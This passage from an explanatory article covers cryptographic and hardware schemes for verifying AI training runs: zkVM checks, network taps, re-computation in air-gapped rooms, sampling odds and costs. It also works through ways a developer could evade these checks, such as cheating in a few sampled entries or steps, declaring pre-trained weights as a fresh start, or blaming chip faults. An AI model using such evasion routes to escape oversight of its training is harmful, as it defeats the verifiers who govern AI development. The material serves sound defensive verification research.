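5. At the end, the verifier signs the last link of the chain. Only then does it reveal a secret seed, to which it committed before training, and this seed determines which steps, layers and numbers it will check.
6. The developer reloads the weights for those steps, repeats the calculations on its own GPUs and proves that the results agree with the specification, the Merkle roots and the taps' hashes.

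The published hash is:

H( H(specification), root(dataset), root(W₀) )

The taps are there because the developer produces all the other evidence and could otherwise invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place. In the stronger version, the verifier owns and installs the taps. A weaker version uses network cards with signed firmware, which is easier to deploy but requires the verifier to trust the cards' maker.

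### Floating-point checks inside a proof

The proofs run in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is far too slow to repeat the training itself, so the developer's GPUs supply the intermediate numbers and the zkVM only checks them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues specify eight special circuits for these checks, covering the arithmetic of a language model and two kinds of hash.

The most important circuit checks one multiplication and one addition in the chip's own floating-point format. For example, if inputs have two significant digits and running totals have four, multiplying 1.2 by 3.4 gives 4.08, and adding this to a total of 98.76 gives 102.84, which the chip rounds to 102.8. The circuit splits each number into its digits and exponent, which are whole numbers, and checks the product, the alignment and the rounding. Each check takes about 90 constraints. Activation functions are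 simpler, because a bfloat16 number has only 65,536 possible values and a table can list the result for each.

Freivalds' check of a matrix product would reject correct results here, because the two sides of its equation round differently in floating point. The zkVM therefore recomputes a random selection of the product's entries. In this model, an entry is typically the sum of 16,384 products, and computing it takes about 1.5 million constraints.

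The standard number of entries is 4,605 for each matrix product. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the chance of detection is:

1 − (1 − f)^4,605

For 2,048 tokens, the output of one layer has about 34 million entries, which gives these results:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Number of wrong entries | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | All but about 1 in 10^20 |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 99% |
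| 0.01% | 3,360 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 336 | 4.5% |

The designers emphasise the 1 per cent figure, which makes the check look stronger than it is against a careful cheat. To catch a 0.01 per cent deviation 99 times out of 100, the verifier would need to sample about 46,000 entries, which would take ten times the proving work. A check of a full step samples every matrix, so it would almost certainly catch a developer who altered 0.01 per cent of the entries in all of them. It would usually miss one who altered 0.01 per cent of a single matrix, which is about 87,000 weights in the largest matrices.

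These odds also apply only if the verifier samples a step in which the developer cheated. With 1,000 steps sampled, a developer who cheated in 1 per cent of all steps would escape detection about once in 23,000 runs. One who cheated in a single step out of 100,000 would escape 99 times out of 100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and say their design is meant to detect bulk cheating and does not offer the near-certainty of an ordinary zero-knowledge proof.

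### Three kinds of proof

The *genesis proof* covers the first step. After the developer publishes its commitment, the verifier picks random items from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. The proof would fail if the specification did not match the software that actually runs.

*Step proofs* follow during or after the run. The verifier chooses a step, a table of numbers and random positions in that table, and the developer proves that the entries at those positions are correct. Each layer's output must have the same Merkle root as the next layer's input, and each step must begin with the weights that the previous step produced. If the numbers also crossed a network cable, the proof shows that they match what the tap hashed.

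An *ex-ante attestation* is a promise the developer makes before training and must keep throughout, such as a limit on computation. If the limit is 10^25 operations and each step takes 10^20, the run can have at most 100,000 steps. Other promises might exclude a kind of training, or cap the share of the data that a public classifier flags as harmful. The design adds a running total to every step proof. But the developer proves only the sampled steps, so the limit actually depends on the length of the committed chain and on the taps.

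A limit on computation is easier to check than most other claims because exceeding it leaves large traces. A model with wider layers than declared has more weights, so the Merkle tree has the wrong shape. Extra layers produce extra messages and gradients that don't match. Extra steps show up in the taps' count of messages between servers. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the input data catch it with this probability:

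1 − α^(−Q)

To detect extra data with 99 per cent probability, a verifier needs seven checks if the data was doubled, 49 if it grew by 10 per cent, and about 460 if it grew by 1 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of this kind would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

A developer could still get around the limit because the commitment fixes the starting weights but doesn't show that they were random. The developer could carry out 10^25 operations on another cluster, declare the resulting weights as the starting point, and then complete a fully verified run of another 10^25. The paper leaves proof of where the starting weights came from to a later version. Choi and colleagues' rule, which derives the starting weights from a public seed, would prevent this if the zkVM could check the derivation exactly.

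### Estimated costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the training-side overhead at 2 to 10 per cent, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Nobody has measured this on a model of the intended size.

| Source of overhead | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Merkle roots during training | 0.5–1.5% | A target for improved software; they put a simpler version at 1.6–3.3% |
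| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated |

The overhead of bit-exact training rises with the length of the texts. It was 1.6 per cent for 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192, and would probably be higher for longer texts.

The test also used a simple way of dividing a model among GPUs. Larger runs usually split individual matrix products among the GPUs in a server as well, then add up the pieces after every layer. The existing settings that fix the order of these additions reduce the connection's speed by 64 or 89 per cent. The researchers write that this could lengthen each step by 6 to 10 per cent, which would bring the total increase to 8 to 20 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper they expect the effect to be small, because chips can calculate while they communicate. They propose a custom routine to avoid the delay, but it doesn't exist yet.

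Proving is an additional cost. For 100,000 training steps, the researchers suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of parts of layers, 100 of several consecutive layers and 10 of full steps. Together, these checks would cost about $326,000, or a third of 1 per cent of the training cost. Proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. These figures assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints a second, which they concede may be optimistic.

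They also assume a step of only 2,048 tokens. To check one entry of a weight's gradient, the zkVM must sum contributions from every token in the batch. With a 4-million-token batch, each sum is about 2,000 times as long, and proving a full step at the same sampling rate would cost roughly $800,000 instead of $14,000. The verifier could check only a sample of the tokens, but cheating could then also go undetected in the tokens it skips.

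Storage is a similar problem. The paper budgets 81 TB for the weights from the last 100 steps, but the verifier chooses its sample only after the run has ended, when the earlier weights are gone. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 PB, not counting the optimiser's averages. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recreate the steps between them exactly. Or the verifier could divide the run into short windows and check each one before the developer deletes its data.

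### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be the middle of 2029. This depends on progress with 13 open problems:

| Area | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for floating-point matrix products; fewer constraints per multiplication; a proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training |
| Exact training | A faster fixed-order backward pass for attention; circuits for different makes of chip |
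| Outside evidence | An open design for fast taps; matching network messages to tables of numbers; evidence of traffic inside servers; telling chip faults from cheating |
| Wider use | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; several data centres; automatic conversion of training code into a specification |

They single out three as critical: the attention calculation, the matching of network messages, and the proof of backpropagation. The proof of backpropagation is the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

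The paper states at one point that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a million weights or more. This is wrong as written, because Kaizen and zkDL both proved complete training steps, including the backward pass, for networks with about 10 million weights, and the paper itself mentions zkDL's results. The paper later restates the claim in a narrower, more defensible form: nobody has proved backpropagation for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Kaizen and zkDL used fixed-point arithmetic and simpler networks, but they are still good evidence that the backward pass itself isn't a fundamental obstacle. The main risk therefore lies in the floating-point circuits and the size of the model.

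Chip faults can also undermine a scheme that requires exact matches. Large operators see about one silent calculation error for every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 of them. If the verifier checked a step containing an error, an honest developer would get different numbers when repeating it and be unable to match its own commitments. With 1,000 errors spread over 100,000 steps, this could happen in about one checked step in a hundred. If the verifier excused such mismatches, a dishonest developer could blame chip faults for mismatches caused by cheating.

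The matching problem arises because a tap records packets, while the developer commits to tables of numbers. The software that moves data between GPUs splits these tables and partly sums them in transit, and its format changes with the settings. Someone would have to define and maintain a documented format, or persuade the manufacturer to support one.

### Purpose-built verification chips

The alternative is to design new chips for verification. Proposals include a processor that monitors an AI chip's memory and a small chip added to network cards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such hardware would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install, which is much longer than the 36-month forecast. A few companies would also control the designs, which is a problem for states that don't trust those companies. Open designs would address this, but governments would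 first have to agree on one.

Even if a chip's design is open, the factory may not have followed it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden weakness into a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. This left the circuit layout unchanged and would have been very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya therefore recommends giving mutually trusted processors a very low priority.

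### Re-computation first, proofs as the fallback

Cankaya's paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It describes a system for two hostile states, each helped by all its domestic companies, in which neither side has to trust the other's chips:

1. Taps copy and hash all traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. They have fixed circuits and run no software that anyone could hack.
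2. The hashes go to both sides. The developer recomputes them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The developer keeps the original data and a list of what each part of the traffic was.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching data into an air-gapped room, one with no outside connection, inside its own data centre.
5. At least three small clusters in the room repeat the computation. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third.
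6. A short verdict leaves the room only if all the clusters agree on it, and both sides see everything that leaves.

Neither side can cheat alone, because the verifier's cluster would not approve a false record and the developer's cluster would block a message containing stolen weights. The parts both sides have to trust are simple optical components, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

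Re-running a large model requires fast GPUs that neither side may fully trust. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple computer. This computer sends the GPUs the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed result, then compares that result with the GPUs' output itself. A compromised GPU therefore can't simply return the claimed result.

Cankaya calls this re-computation "tentative plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs "tentative plan B", mainly because off-the-shelf parts could make the re-computation system deployable within weeks or months of an agreement. Re-computation can also use the original floating-point arithmetic, while reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof remains unsolved. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture. Finally, an ordinary computer can run any new test on old records, including software that judges whether a model's answers served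 a forbidden purpose.

A major advantage of proofs is that no device belonging to the verifier would ever handle the developer's secrets. Cankaya would switch to them if they matured. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are trying to provide private architectures and exact floating-point checks, among other things, so their design could eventually become the alternative.

Sampling already makes proofs practical for some purposes. Cankaya considers 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day with a model of 13 billion weights. Proving one answer takes 803 seconds on one GPU, so 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, this would take about 1,000 GPUs, or half a per cent of the fleet. These proofs cover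 running finished models and use fixed-point arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how much computation checking training would take.

The design works less well for training in other ways. A few hundred chips can answer requests by themselves, and the traffic that identifies their work is mainly text going in and out. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or record a random sample of the enormous traffic inside it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on that internal traffic, and their taps would have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second on each link.

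Cankaya's design relies on guards, cameras, inspections and sensors that detect hidden radio signals, rather than on mathematics. It can tolerate a small leak into or out of the monitored servers, because a secret training run would need to move a lot of data, but almost no leak from the air-gapped room to the verifier, because even a few bits might matter there. Important parts have not been built, including a fixed-circuit device to remove hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and it leaves basic questions open, such as how to supply the room with power securely.

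### Other ways of training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Many of the largest models are instead mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks (the experts) and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2, for instance, has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for any one token.

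The developer can't write each token's path into the specification because the router chooses it during training. Instead, the developer would have to commit to every routing decision and prove that the router chose the highest-scoring experts, with a fixed rule for ties. The routing also determines which messages cross the network, so matching them to the tables becomes harder. The proving work depends mostly on the experts in use, so a trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model takes much less computation to check than a dense model of that size.

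In reinforcement learning, a developer can't commit to the full dataset in advance, because the model learns from its own answers, which don't exist until training is under way. The developer could instead commit to the seed behind the random choices in each answer, then prove that the model at that point in training would have produced it. The developer also has to prove the reward that each answer received. This is fairly simple if a program assigns the reward by checking arithmetic or running code. If another neural network assigns it, that network needs its own verified training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where fixed rules can decide the reward.

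When several data centres share one training run, different companies or countries may control the cables between them. Each verifier would then tap only part of the network, and someone would have to combine their records despite delays and different clocks. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that splitting a run across data centres will lose little efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

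### Runs that nobody declares

A developer who wants to hide a training run will not publish a commitment to it, so all the proofs in these designs could succeed while the developer trains a forbidden model elsewhere.

Inside a known data centre, the verifier can compare the declared work with the capacity of the chips. Power meters and other sensors give an estimate of how much computing took place, and re-running samples of the declared work shows how much it should have needed. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an estimate accurate to within 10 per cent could miss 3 × 10^25 operations over 90 days, which is close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

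Taps help because hidden work still has to get data and code into the cluster and results out. If the verifier can explain all outgoing traffic from the declared work, there is little room for a secret run. Cankaya also suggests memory challenges, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at short notice. A machine that still held a hidden model would not have space for all the data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take measurably longer. Clearing a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. Nobody has yet shown that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network.

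None of these devices can find a data centre that no inspector knows about. To find one, a verifier has to rely on chip records, satellite images, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Hiding a run of this size means hiding thousands of chips and their power supply for months, and keeping everyone involved quiet.

### Law and adoption

An obvious first use is checking the amount of computation that developers report under existing rules. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Llama run used almost four times that many, but fewer than the 10^26 in the revoked US order. Under both sets of rules, regulators relied on developers' own figures. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no technical way to check such claims, so a regulator could not yet have demanded a proof of this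 kind. The "double-blind" evaluation that Google DeepMind announced two months later protected the testing of a finished model but did not cover its training.

A national regulator may not need zero-knowledge proofs if the law lets it read a company's records, question staff and visit data centres, since these are much simpler ways to check a claimed amount of computation. Cryptographic proofs become valuable when the verifier isn't allowed to see the records, as between rival states, or when a company fears that an inspector would leak its secrets.

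Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification technology has to be ready before treaty negotiations begin, because states won't seriously discuss limits they can't check. As a precedent, Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

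Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, which companies could join voluntarily or run with government AI safety institutes, and for teams that try to break each proposal. They also want safeguards against the verifiers, since a system that can inspect every large data centre could expose trade secrets and concentrate power. They suggest that if the same devices could shut chips down, several parties should have to approve any shutdown. They add that a perfectly verified limit on operations or test scores would help only if staying below it kept the model safe, which requires a separate analysis.
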